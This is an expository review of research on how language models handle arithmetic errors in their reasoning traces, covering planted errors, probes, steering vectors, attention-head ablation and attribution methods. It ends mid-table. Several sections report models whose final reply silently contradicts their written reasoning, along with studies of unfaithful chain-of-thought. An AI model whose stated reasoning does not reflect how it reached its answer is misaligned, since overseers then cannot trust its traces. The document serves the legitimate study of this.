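A model may miss a mistake even when it has time to look for one. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined how four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge a simple sum: Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a version of it with extra mathematical training, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini. Each model read a short solution and completed the sentence "The above reasoning is" with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

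Every problem added two one-digit numbers to get a sum between 10 and 19. In one example, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution gives the result twice: "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." So a wrong 16 can replace the first 13, the second or both. The table shows how often the models both rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct version.

| Where the wrong 16 appears | Qwen | Qwen-Math | Llama | Phi |
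|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the equals sign | 61% | 99% | 88% | 90% |
| In the final sentence | 59% | 99% | 86% | 89% |
| In both places | 12% | 3% | 12% | 41% |

When the text stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models gave the correct sum every time. Yet Qwen-Math, which almost always noticed when one of the two written results was wrong, almost never noticed when both were wrong in the same way. The models were apparently comparing the two results with each other instead of checking them against the correct sum.

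Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. They estimated how much each connection between components affected the verdict, using a fast approximation of activation patching, a method that replaces hidden states in one run with those from another to see what changes. Less than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' behavior, and most of these were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number.

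Some of the connections lead to attention heads that the researchers call consistency heads, which respond strongly when a digit of the final number matches the corresponding digit after the equals sign. One of them is in layer 12 of Qwen's 28 layers. It responds the same way to 16 and 16 as to 13 and 13, because both digits match in each case. With 13 and 16, only the first digit matches.

To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers gave Qwen a solution with 16 in both places. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from a solution in which only the first number was wrong. Qwen then became much better at detecting the repeated error, and the same method worked in the other models. But they also made the inserted patterns more than three times as strong as normal, so the experiment shows that a few heads can change the verdict but may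 exaggerate their usual influence.

The connections that produce 13 after "5 + 8 =" are mostly in the higher layers, and probes (small classifiers trained on the hidden states) could reliably read the correct sum only there. The comparison happens earlier, in the middle layers, so it can't use that sum. A sum that forms in layer 22 can't reach a check in layer 12, even at a later position in the text.

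Differences between the models give this explanation only mixed support. Phi was the best at detecting repeated errors, and probes could already read the sum fairly well in its middle layers. But the paper also reports moderate success with probes in the middle layers of Qwen-Math, which was the worst at detecting these errors.

A stronger test gives the early layers the result directly. All of the sums begin with 1, so only the second digit can be wrong. In Qwen, the researchers took the layer 22 hidden state at the first digit of the wrong 16 and added it to the layer 1 state at the second digit. At the first digit, the model is about to predict the second, so the state there presumably holds the correct 3. The early layers then receive that 3 together with the written 6.

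This raised Qwen's accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 points, with little loss on solutions where only the first number was wrong. Qwen-Math and Phi also improved greatly, while Llama gained less. At least three of the models had information that would have exposed the error, but it came too late for the check.

These results help explain why, in Yee and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 repaired far fewer errors when the wrong number appeared twice, even though the calculation was no harder. A model that compares written numbers loses its best clue to an error when those numbers match. However, Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only one-digit addition, on models far smaller than GPT-4, and they limit their conclusion to smaller models.

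However, the late timing of the addition doesn't explain the copying in Liu's experiments. A model writes its answer after its last layer, when a sum from layer 22 is already available. If it still writes the wrong number, that may be because the answer after a finished trace normally repeats the trace's result.

Probes, which are programs trained to read a model's hidden states, can find information that the model does not use. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on three-digit addition. The probes could read both the model's upcoming result and the correct one, even when the two differed. Detectors based on this work predicted whether the model's result was right with more than 90% accuracy. Probes trained on plain sums also worked well on traces for addition-only GSM8K problems. When Sun and colleagues used them to choose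 which steps the model should redo, its accuracy improved and few correct steps changed.

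## What do models trained to reason at length do with an error in their own trace?

Liu's models had to answer at once, so they had no room to check anything. Developers instead train reasoning models to write a long trace, with checks and changes of direction, before a separate reply to the user. Such a model can explicitly correct a planted error after it appears, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that the model recovered silently. The reply often contains worked steps too, where the model can recompute again.

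Models that aren't trained to reason at length often leave their own errors uncorrected even when they could fix them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that correct an error when a user makes it but not when the same error is in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that this gap is small or absent in reasoning models. On its tests, Qwen3-32B averaged 5% accuracy with thinking turned off and 89% with it turned on. Adding the word "Wait" with thinking off raised accuracy to 79%, so in most cases the model could evidently fix the error but didn't look for it.

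### Wrong steps and invented facts

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each model's own correct trace at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, disturbed it in one of seven ways and let the same model continue:

- a correct next step from another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace up to that point
- random characters that made the last step unreadable
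- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong next step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a train of thought on an unrelated topic

A model counted as "majority-robust" on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations were correct. By this measure, most of the models were close to perfect after most of the disturbances. The table gives a finer measure, the share of all continuations that reached the correct answer, for 600 competition math problems.

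| Model | Correct step, at 10% | Wrong step, at 10% | Invented fact, at 10% | Wrong step, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 93.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 91.9% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
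| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 98.7% |

The correct step serves as a baseline because it also interrupts the model with text that the model did not write. Compared with the correct step, the wrong step lowered the smallest model's score by 3.5 points and no other model's by more than 2. Phi-4 did slightly better after the wrong step.

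The smallest model was the least robust, but size made little consistent difference among the others. The timing of the inserted step mattered more. The smallest model scored 82% after an early wrong step and 93% after a late one. When the inserted step was correct, its score rose similarly, from 85% after an early step to 96% after a late one. Early interruptions therefore seem to do more harm mainly because the model still has most of the problem to solve.

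These figures may not reflect how often models repair errors in general. All nine models had already solved all 600 problems, and the question and the model's own earlier steps were still available. Some of the "wrong" steps may also not have been wrong. In the paper's example, the task is to find a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the number. (The answer is 64, because 564 = 576 − 12.) The supposedly wrong step is that 500 plus the number equals 12 less than nine times the number, which is correct.

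The invented fact in the same example, a rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, is false. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B immediately and explicitly corrected it, writing "Wait, no, that's not quite right" before going back to the wording of the problem.

Models recover from their own failures much less often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on unedited traces. On MATH500, reasoning models recovered from 41% of detected failures, and chat models from 18%. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the chat models recovered more often.

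Von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps into the model's reasoning on logic problems, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between them. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five, while QwQ-32B's fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%.

In another test, one model continued a disturbed trace that a different model had begun. QwQ-32B was majority-robust on 97% of problems when it continued the smallest model's traces. The smallest model was majority-robust on only 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, about the same as the 65% it reached on its own. The continuing model's ability therefore seems to matter much more than the quality of the trace it is given.

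### Noise, paraphrases and the word "wait"

Irrelevant text sometimes did far more damage than false mathematics. When an unrelated train of thought was inserted after the first 10% of the trace, 49% of EXAONE-Deep-32B's continuations were correct. A Wikipedia paragraph inserted late in the trace lowered QwQ-32B to 77%. Random characters were less harmful, but they still lowered Llama-Nemotron-8B to 88% when inserted early.

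Replacing the first 10% of the trace with a paraphrase, which was meant to be harmless, lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to 81% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 78%. Some paraphrases may have lost a detail, but GPT-5.1 classified 93% of a sample of the mathematics paraphrases as equivalent to the originals, so lost details are unlikely to explain all of an 18-point drop.

Von Recum and colleagues attribute much of this effect to a loss of doubt. They had a language model check the 20 sentences after each disturbance for doubts about whether the earlier reasoning was correct or relevant, such as "Wait, actually, is that correct?" In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most disturbances and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a paraphrase, it fell to 8%, apparently because the paraphrase had removed the hesitant phrases and the model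 continued in the same confident style.

The researchers conclude that doubt is central to recovery, but the evidence is weaker for wrong numbers than for distractions. Doubt was only slightly more common in continuations that ended correctly. In the logic problems, adding "Wait" after a disturbance raised majority robustness by 7 to 21 points when the disturbance was unrelated text, but by no more than about one point when it was a wrong step or an invented fact, where there was less room for improvement. In one example, a model also wrote "Wait" after a correct step, then checked the step and agreed with it, so the word may be a reaction to unfamiliar text as well as to errors.

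Models also need to write extra text to recover. The next table shows the average change in trace length across all five positions, excluding the inserted material.

| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Invented fact | Wikipedia text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +32% | +66% | +665% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | +10% | +15% | +54% | −62% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +16% | +18% | +167% | −44% |
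| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +404% | +390% | +392% | +625% | +331% |

In the first three models, a wrong step added 8 to 18 percentage points more length than a correct one, so the explicit re-checking added fairly little text. Phi-4's traces became about five times as long even after a correct step, so the error didn't cause the increase. QwQ-32B is an exception to the explanation based on doubt. Paraphrasing shortened its traces by 44%, but the model still answered correctly about 99% of the time.

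### Wrong reasoning followed by a correct reply

Most of the recoveries in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* look quite different. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH500, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace, put an arithmetic error in the first suitable calculation and stopped. The researchers placed this text at the start of a reasoning model's trace, let the model continue, and checked the trace's conclusion separately from the final answer.

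One of the problems is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B, the largest model in the study, continued the trace with 16 − 6 = 10 and got $20. In its reply, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × $2 = $18, which is correct.

The error propagated to the end of the trace but did not appear in the reply. The paper calls this hidden self-correction, and it is a form of silent recovery. But the reply shows every step of the recomputation, so Yee and colleagues might have called the recovery "faithful".

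The three R1 models recovered like this in most of the GSM8K cases and in 41% to 58% of the MATH500 cases. On GSM8K, they corrected fewer than 6% of the errors in the trace itself, but Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of the errors in its GSM8K traces and 82% in its MATH500 traces.

The R1 models made surprisingly few open corrections here, given how much doubt von Recum and colleagues saw after planted errors. For example, 99% of R1-14B's continuations were correct after their early wrong steps on competition problems. On the much easier GSM8K training problems with GPT-5's errors, it answered only 81% correctly. One likely reason is the style of the text before the error. Von Recum and colleagues kept at least the first tenth of the model's own trace, while here GPT-5 wrote everything up to the error in short, confident steps. R1-14B also scored 81% after an early paraphrase, although the match may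 be a coincidence.

The researchers first checked whether the models had memorized the answers. They had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers, names and settings, then planted errors in the traces for the new problems. The R1 models still gave correct answers after wrong traces in 69% to 72% of cases, and Qwen3-4B did in 49%, so memorization can't explain most of the recoveries.

### Does the correct answer come from the question or from the trace?

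The study used several variants of the procedure to test the other possible explanation, that the model ignores its trace and starts again from the question. In one, the researchers ended the reasoning right after the planted error, so the model had to go straight to its reply. In another, they hid the question, so the model had only the wrong trace to work from. In a third, they made the reply begin with "Based on my thinking above". The table shows how often the model answered GSM8K questions correctly despite the wrong trace.

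| Model | Normal | Reasoning ended at once | Question hidden | "Based on my thinking above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 81% | 12% | 12% |
| R1-8B | 55% | 67% | 41% | 32% |
| R1-14B | 77% | 78% | 62% | 55% |
| R1-32B | 74% | 80% | 67% | 63% |

Models could still recover when their reasoning was ended immediately. The large jump for Qwen3-4B partly reflects how the cases are counted, because errors it would normally correct in the trace now had to be corrected in the reply. But counting corrections in both places, it recovered in only 63% of cases in the normal version, compared with 81% when its reasoning was ended immediately. On these easy problems, continuing from the error apparently made this model less likely to recover.

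This variant doesn't show where the correct values came from, because the question was still visible. When the question was hidden, R1-32B still recovered in 67% of cases, so it usually didn't need the question.

The researchers take this as evidence that the models don't just ignore the wrong trace and start again. That is only partly right, because hiding the question doesn't remove the inputs. In the eggs example, the wrong trace still mentions the 3, the 4, the 16 and the $2, and R1-32B copied all of these numbers and recomputed the results from them. To rule out a fresh solution, the experimenter would have to remove the inputs as well. The model would then have nothing to recompute from, as in Kwon's test with notes that contained only a wrong total.

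The third variant shows that the opening of the reply affects the recovery rate. Asking R1-8B to base its answer on its reasoning lowered its rate from 55% to 32%. The paper describes the effect as slight, but on MATH500 the rate for R1-32B also fell from 54% to 32%. In many cases, the models could give either the correct answer or the one that followed from the trace, and a few words could change which one they gave.

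On GSM8K, adding "Wait" after the error reduced silent recoveries in R1-32B from 74% to 30%. The researchers explain that the model now made many of the corrections in the trace. A model with a low rate of silent recovery may therefore still handle errors well, if it corrects them openly.

### A direction in the hidden states

The study also searched the models' hidden states for something that distinguishes these recoveries from ordinary answers. The researchers ran each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions twice, once with a correct trace and once with a planted error that the model left in its trace. Both runs had to end in the correct answer. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each reply and took the mean difference:

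v = mean over questions of (h with error − h without error)

They call v the critique vector. To find out what it represents, they converted it into words, much as a model's last layer converts a hidden state into the next token. The closest words included "Wait", "however" and the Chinese for "but actually" for R1-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

The researchers then added the vector to the hidden states while a model was writing, a method called steering:

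h′ = h + α · v

Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors on GSM8K rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to just above 50% with α = −1. The 77% is higher than in the earlier tests, which didn't use random sampling. On ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a written solution, steering with α = 1 improved error detection by about 5 points. The vector for the word "wrong" had no such consistent effect.

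Steering produced only small gains on problems without planted errors. The largest was about 7 points, for Qwen3-4B on a 30-problem competition, which amounts to two more correct answers. R1-14B lost a point on GSM8K. Steering also sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions, which would be expected if the vector makes a model more likely to reject any earlier text, correct or not.

It is less certain that the vector captures how a model detects an error. The hidden states come from the reply, where the model is already writing numbers that contradict its trace, so the vector may reflect that contradiction or just the presence of a faulty trace. To check this, the researchers tested their probe, which they had trained to separate the two kinds of runs, on runs where the model had not recovered. It still labeled 64% to 68% of them as recoveries. A probe that responded only to recovery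 should rarely do this, so this one probably responds in part to the faulty trace itself. The paper, however, treats the result as close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A second probe, trained only on runs with a planted error, gives better support. It distinguished recoveries from failures well in all four models, so the hidden states contain information about the outcome beyond the fact that the trace is wrong. However, the replies in the two groups also differ in content, so this doesn't show that the model had detected the error before it began to write the correct numbers.

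Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether its trace was correct. The probe ranked a correct trace above a wrong one 95% of the time, although the models' stated confidence was almost the same for both, at 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. The researchers could not use this signal to fix the errors, and they call it "diagnostic, not causal".

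The two results don't necessarily conflict. A model can usually correct a planted arithmetic slip once it looks again, so making it more suspicious helps. Its own failures may come from a wrong approach or missing knowledge, which suspicion alone doesn't correct. In the earlier rough estimate, steering can raise d, the share of errors that the model doubts, but may raise r, the chance of then finding the right value, only a little. Yuan and colleagues' probe may also respond partly to how difficult a problem is. It already ranked 79% of pairs correctly after the first step, when many traces that later fail may not contain an error yet.

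### Error correction, or a trace that didn't determine the answer?

R1-32B gives the correct answer, $18, after its reasoning trace reaches $20. This is good for a user who only wants the right result, but it is a problem for anyone reading the trace to predict the model's answer.

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested how much writing a reply changes the final answer. They took finished traces for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ended each with an unsupported sentence giving a different, false answer. R1-7B followed that sentence 77% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 23% of the time when it could first write an explanation in its reply. For R1-32B, the figures were 40% and 17%. This bears out the earlier warning about forced answers, at least when the rest of the trace supports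 a different answer.

QwQ-32B rarely followed the false conclusion in either case (12% and 17%). It usually rejected the conclusion without the extra steps in the reply, so it can't have needed them. But the correct reasoning was still in the trace, so the model may have relied on that instead of solving the problem again.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, treat silent corrections as failures. They began the reasoning of 12 open models with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. A response counted as faithful only if its reasoning and answer agreed, it identified the flaw whenever it abandoned the argument, and the argument changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. About half of the responses met these conditions overall, but only 28% did in mathematics and 24% in programming, compared with 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that the results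 differ because models have to fix an error to finish a calculation, whereas either side of a legal question can often be defended.

The last condition makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of honesty. A model that openly points out the flaw and returns to its original answer fails, just like one that corrects it silently, because neither conclusion has changed. Han and colleagues report that most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument, so these open corrections can't account for the whole result. In the GPT-OSS models, the inconsistency often came right after the flawed argument, when the model started reasoning toward a different answer without explaining why. In the Qwen and R1 models, it came later, between the reasoning and the reply, as in the eggs example.

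Reinforcement learning seems to make models less likely to follow their traces. Han and colleagues found a lower share of faithful responses when developers had added reinforcement learning to training on example answers, at 46% instead of 60% for MiMo-7B and 51% instead of 61% for Olmo-3-7B. Xiong and colleagues found that a version of R1-32B with further reinforcement learning followed altered conclusions in 30% of the GPQA cases, compared with 41% for R1-32B itself. This kind of training mostly rewards correct final answers, so a model gets no reward for staying consistent with a wrong trace. Some of the drop in Han and colleagues' score could be an improvement, if the models had learned to reject flawed arguments openly.

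The two readings are also compatible, because a model can rely on some parts of a trace and not on others. In the version of the eggs problem with the hidden question, R1-32B had to take the quantities and the order of the steps from its trace, but it replaced all three results with its own arithmetic. It could do this because each step was easy enough to redo in a short reply.

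## How can we tell which earlier text a model drew a number from?

A model that writes 9 after a planted 5 may have read another copy of the 3, used the hidden state at the "=" sign, or subtracted 20 from 23 again. All three give the same answer, so researchers distinguish them by tracing how information moves inside the model or by removing possible sources and seeing when the answer changes.

### What an attention weight measures

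We can start with attention, because it is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between positions. Suppose the apples trace has reached "3 + 6 =" and one head puts 80% of its weight on the 3. The weight aᵢⱼ for that position is then 0.8 in the sum from the first section, Σ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W. The hidden state at the 3 therefore makes up most of the mixture that the head multiplies by W to produce its output.

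This doesn't prove that the model used the written 3. The matrix W determines which part of the state the head passes on, and that part may have nothing to do with the number's value. By the middle layers, the state can also include information that other heads brought in from the 23, the 20 and the "=" sign, so a head that reads the state at a planted 5 might still pick up the correct 3. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it attends somewhere even when it has nothing useful to read. Later layers may also not use what the head passes on.

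A low weight doesn't rule a number out either, because the number can arrive through a position in between that has already read it.

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a model reads a sequence of numbers from number theory and gives the most attention to positions 11 and 13. The researchers used activation patching to measure how much each position affects the output. Position 31 had the largest effect, although it received almost no attention. Position 13 came second, and position 11 wasn't in the top ten.

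Attention is even harder to interpret when numbers repeat. According to *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), when a trace repeats a step, attention tends to concentrate on the later occurrence. So a high weight on the second 3 in the apples trace would not show that the model needed that copy, because it might have used the first 3 just as well if the second had been missing.

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, combined attention weights with a check on what each head contributes. They had the open model Llama-2 7B solve puzzles about invented creatures ("Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus") by writing out the steps. They converted each head's output into a word to find the heads that supplied the next word of the trace, then followed the attention backwards. Some heads took the word from the question, others from the trace, and a few from the worked examples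 in the prompt, where the same word played a different role. These pathways ran in parallel, so a single word can have several sources.

### Removing one number at a time

A more direct test is to blank out an earlier number and see whether the model becomes less likely to write the next one. Let N be the set of all earlier numbers, and let v(S) be a score for how strongly the model predicts the next number when it can see only the numbers in S. The effect of removing number i is

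v(N) − v(N without i)

Removing a value from the earlier text to see whether the output changes works well when the model has only one source for that value. If there are several copies, removing one may change nothing because the model can read another.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model added three-digit numbers in steps, as in "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed 511 to 611 in one or both places and checked whether the model then wrote 641. They did the same with other numbers in 256 traces.

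| Changed number | Model follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When both copies of this intermediate value had the same wrong value, the model followed them every time. Changing only one copy at a time might therefore give the false impression that the model mostly ignores the value.

Removing one piece of text at a time can also overstate how much each piece contributes. To get 3 from "23 - 20", a model needs both numbers, so removing either one can eliminate the result. Each number then appears responsible for the entire effect, and the two measured effects add up to twice the total.

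### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with both problems by testing each number in combination with every possible set of the others:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that don't contain i

Here n is the number of candidates, and |S| is the number in S. The second bracket is the gain from revealing number i when the numbers in S are already visible. The first bracket weights that gain by the chance that exactly the numbers in S come before i when we reveal the numbers in random order.

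Suppose a trace contains three copies of a value, A, B and C, and the model writes the value only if at least two copies are available to it. Let v be 1 if the model writes the value and 0 otherwise. Removing A leaves two copies, so v stays at 1 and the effect is 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of B and C, so none of them appears to matter when copies are removed one at a time.

For the Shapley value of A, we need all four sets of other copies:

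| Copies already visible | Weight | Gain from adding A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 1 |
| C | 1/6 | 1 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 |

A makes a difference only when exactly one other copy is visible, so its value is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. B and C also get 1/3, and the three values add up to the full effect of 1. By the same formula, the 23 and the 20 would each get half the credit for the 3.

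The main drawback is the amount of computation. With n numbers, there are 2ⁿ sets to test, which is 1,024 for 10 numbers and over a billion for 30. *SalaMAnder* (2025) therefore treats each mathematical expression as one unit and estimates the values from a random sample of sets.

### Do stronger models use more sources?

Leo Gao applied Shapley values to traces in 2023, alongside the planted-error test described earlier. He replaced numbers with underscores and measured how this changed the probability of each later number. In an example trace that GPT-4 wrote for the apples problem, the 23 and the 20 appeared to be copied from earlier numbers, and the first 3 depended heavily on the "23 - 20" just before it.

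For each number, Gao set negative Shapley values to zero and scaled the rest so that they added up to 1. He then calculated the entropy of these shares, which measures how widely the credit is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 if one source gets all the credit and ln k if k sources share it equally. The last column below shows Gao's averages converted on this basis into a rough number of equal sources.

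| Model | Mean entropy (nats) | Equal sources |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 0.796 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 0.967 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.133 | 3.1 |

The credit was spread more widely in stronger models. If this held in general, it would help explain why GPT-4 so often recovered when Gao changed a single number. But the averages come from one very well-known example. A model that has memorized the solution may depend only slightly on any number in the trace, and scaling the shares to add up to 1 would make these slight effects look like a wide spread of sources.

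Gao also calculated values only for numbers, because including words would have multiplied the computation required. Any help the model got from the wording therefore remained throughout.

Shapley values also ignore the order of the candidates, but in a trace the second 3 exists because the model had already written the first. Some of the sets blank out the first 3 but keep the second, which gives the model a text it would hardly ever produce. If the model copied the second 3 from the first and then used the second to get 9, the calculation for the 9 credits the second 3 for a value that came from the first.

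Finally, a blank removes information without putting a wrong number in its place, so we can't infer from a high Shapley value whether an error planted at that spot would propagate.

### Removing a whole source

When a value may be stored in many places, an experimenter can remove them all at once. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model counted items in a long prompt and listed each one in the trace. The researchers kept the finished trace but set some of the hidden states to zero before the models gave the final count. Zeroing the states for the records in the prompt left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, but zeroing the states for the trace reduced it to 1% and 15%.

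This is strong evidence that the final count came from the trace rather than from a recount of the prompt. It doesn't show whether the models used the written text or other information in the hidden states at those positions, because the zeros erased both.

### Switching off attention heads

Another approach is to remove the components that might do the copying. *The Readout Shortcut*, the study in which small models copied the last number of a finished trace, did this for Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. On one set of problems, Liu measured how strongly each head attended to the written correct answer from the last position before the forced answer. On other problems, Liu zeroed the contributions of the five heads that had attended to it most strongly.

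| Heads removed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 69.7% | 100% |
| Top five | 79.0% | 64.8% | 100% |
| Five random heads | 99.0% | 70.9% | 100% |

Removing these heads lowered Llama's accuracy by 20 points, while removing random heads made no difference. None of its 21 wrong answers was a straight copy, and 14 were two or three times the correct answer. Liu interprets this as a shift from copying to faulty recomputation, which would mean the heads mattered for copying and the model could still do arithmetic. This is plausible because an extra multiplication would produce such numbers. But 21 errors is a small sample, and a damaged readout might also produce multiples without any recomputation. We also don't know whether Llama copied or recomputed the 79 answers it still got right.

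*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), another study of step-by-step arithmetic, reports contrary examples. After the researchers removed selected heads, the model sometimes copied the answer of a worked example or a conspicuous wrong number from the problem. Removing important heads can evidently increase copying from the wrong place.

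In Qwen, the copying seems to involve many heads. On 200 problems, accuracy was still 86% after Liu removed the top 14 of its 336 heads, but it fell to 68% after 15 and 22% after 20. In Gemma, removing one head in layer 14 lowered accuracy by 19 points. That was the largest drop from any single head, yet the head wasn't among the top five when ranked by attention to the answer.

Setting a head's output to zero also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Liu therefore repeated the test, replacing each head's output with its average over other examples. The loss from Gemma's layer-14 head shrank from 19.4 points to 0.5. In Llama, the largest loss at any number of heads was 6.5 points, so the 20-point drop from zeroing probably exaggerates how much Llama depended on its five heads. Larger groups still mattered in the other two models, where replacing the outputs of 20 heads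 with their averages caused losses of 52 points in Gemma and 33.5 in Qwen.

Liu also used activation patching in Qwen to find heads that could repair the readout when the trace's steps were out of order. Patching in the outputs of 20 heads from the ordered version raised accuracy from 69% to 88%. Only six of these heads were also among the 20 that attended most to the answer.

Qwen's unchanged score after the loss of five heads may also be misleading. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examined a copying task that GPT-2 small solved 99.5% of the time. A model that scores this high can become much less certain and still give the same answer, so Huang measured the probability of the correct word. Removing the five most important heads lowered that probability far more than removing random ones, but Huang couldn't show reliably that these heads mattered more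 for copying than for arithmetic.

Removing almost any heads can do damage in a long task, so a comparison with removing random heads is essential. In the counting study, removing the heads that looked up the next item raised the share of wrong final counts by 100 percentage points in both Qwen and Gemma. Removing random heads from the same layers raised it by 37 points in Qwen and 57 in Gemma.

### Which sentences depend on which?

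In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked at the links between whole sentences in 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B for ten difficult mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

Their first method is resampling. The model continues the trace 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. In the first group, the model may write the same sentence again, which tells us nothing about its effect. The researchers therefore keep only the continuations in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning. If S is the original sentence, T the replacement, and A and A′ the final answers with S and with T, the importance of S is

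D[ p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a link between two sentences, they compare how often the later one, or one like it, appears with S and without it. In a problem about printing page numbers, for example, the calculation "187 - 98 = 89" raised the chance of a later sentence proposing to go through every step again by 17 percentage points.

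The second method keeps the text the same but blocks all later positions from attending to the chosen sentence in any layer. The researchers then measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. This is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

In one trace, the model converts a number from base 16 and gets 419,430. It later repeats the whole conversion, gets 419,430 again and concludes that this seems correct. Blocking the first result markedly affected the model's prediction of that conclusion, as we would expect if the model used the earlier value to check the recomputed one.

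Blocking a sentence hides its "=" sign as well as its numbers, so it also removes the hidden state that an edit to the text leaves in place. But like removing one number, it can leave other copies of the number visible. Here, 419,430 remained visible in four other sentences before the re-check.

The measured effect of calculation sentences depended on the method. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer after each sentence, calculations changed the answer more than any other common type of sentence. When they used resampling instead, calculations had much less effect than sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt. They explain that earlier sentences may already determine which calculations the model will do.

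If an experimenter deletes "23 - 20 = 3" from the apples trace and lets the model continue, it will most likely do the same subtraction again, perhaps in other words, and still answer 9. The deleted sentence therefore gets a score near zero, even if the model always calculates the 9 from the written 3. Resampling identifies where a trace could have gone differently, so a low score for a calculation is no evidence that the model didn't use the result.

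The two methods agreed only modestly, with a rank correlation between their scores of 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues also point out that blocking attention creates an unnatural situation for the model, that a later sentence may have several causes, each sufficient on its own, and that they didn't examine error correction.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant that deletes sentences from the text and measures how the probability of each later sentence changes. On GSM8K, it predicted the effects of deletions up to 15% to 30% better than the attention-blocking method. The standard version deletes only one sentence at a time. If a model used the majority value among three copies of a number, deleting any one copy would change nothing, so all three would score zero.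 A second version also deletes some pairs of sentences, so it can detect such copies if it deletes two of them together.

### When an edit changes the source

All of these methods except reading attention weights disturb the model. Kang and colleagues at Brown University argue that the disturbance can change where the model gets a number. In the addition traces, the model may normally read the written 511. If an experimenter changes one copy to 611, the conflict may cause the model to use another source. The experiment then shows what the model does with an altered trace, which may differ from what it does with its own.

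They tested this by freezing the model's attention. First they recorded its attention patterns on 20 other addition problems with unedited traces. Then they changed the second 511 to 611 and forced the model to use the recorded patterns, so its attention couldn't shift in response to the edit. As a control, they also used patterns recorded on edited traces.

| Attention pattern | Model follows the changed number |
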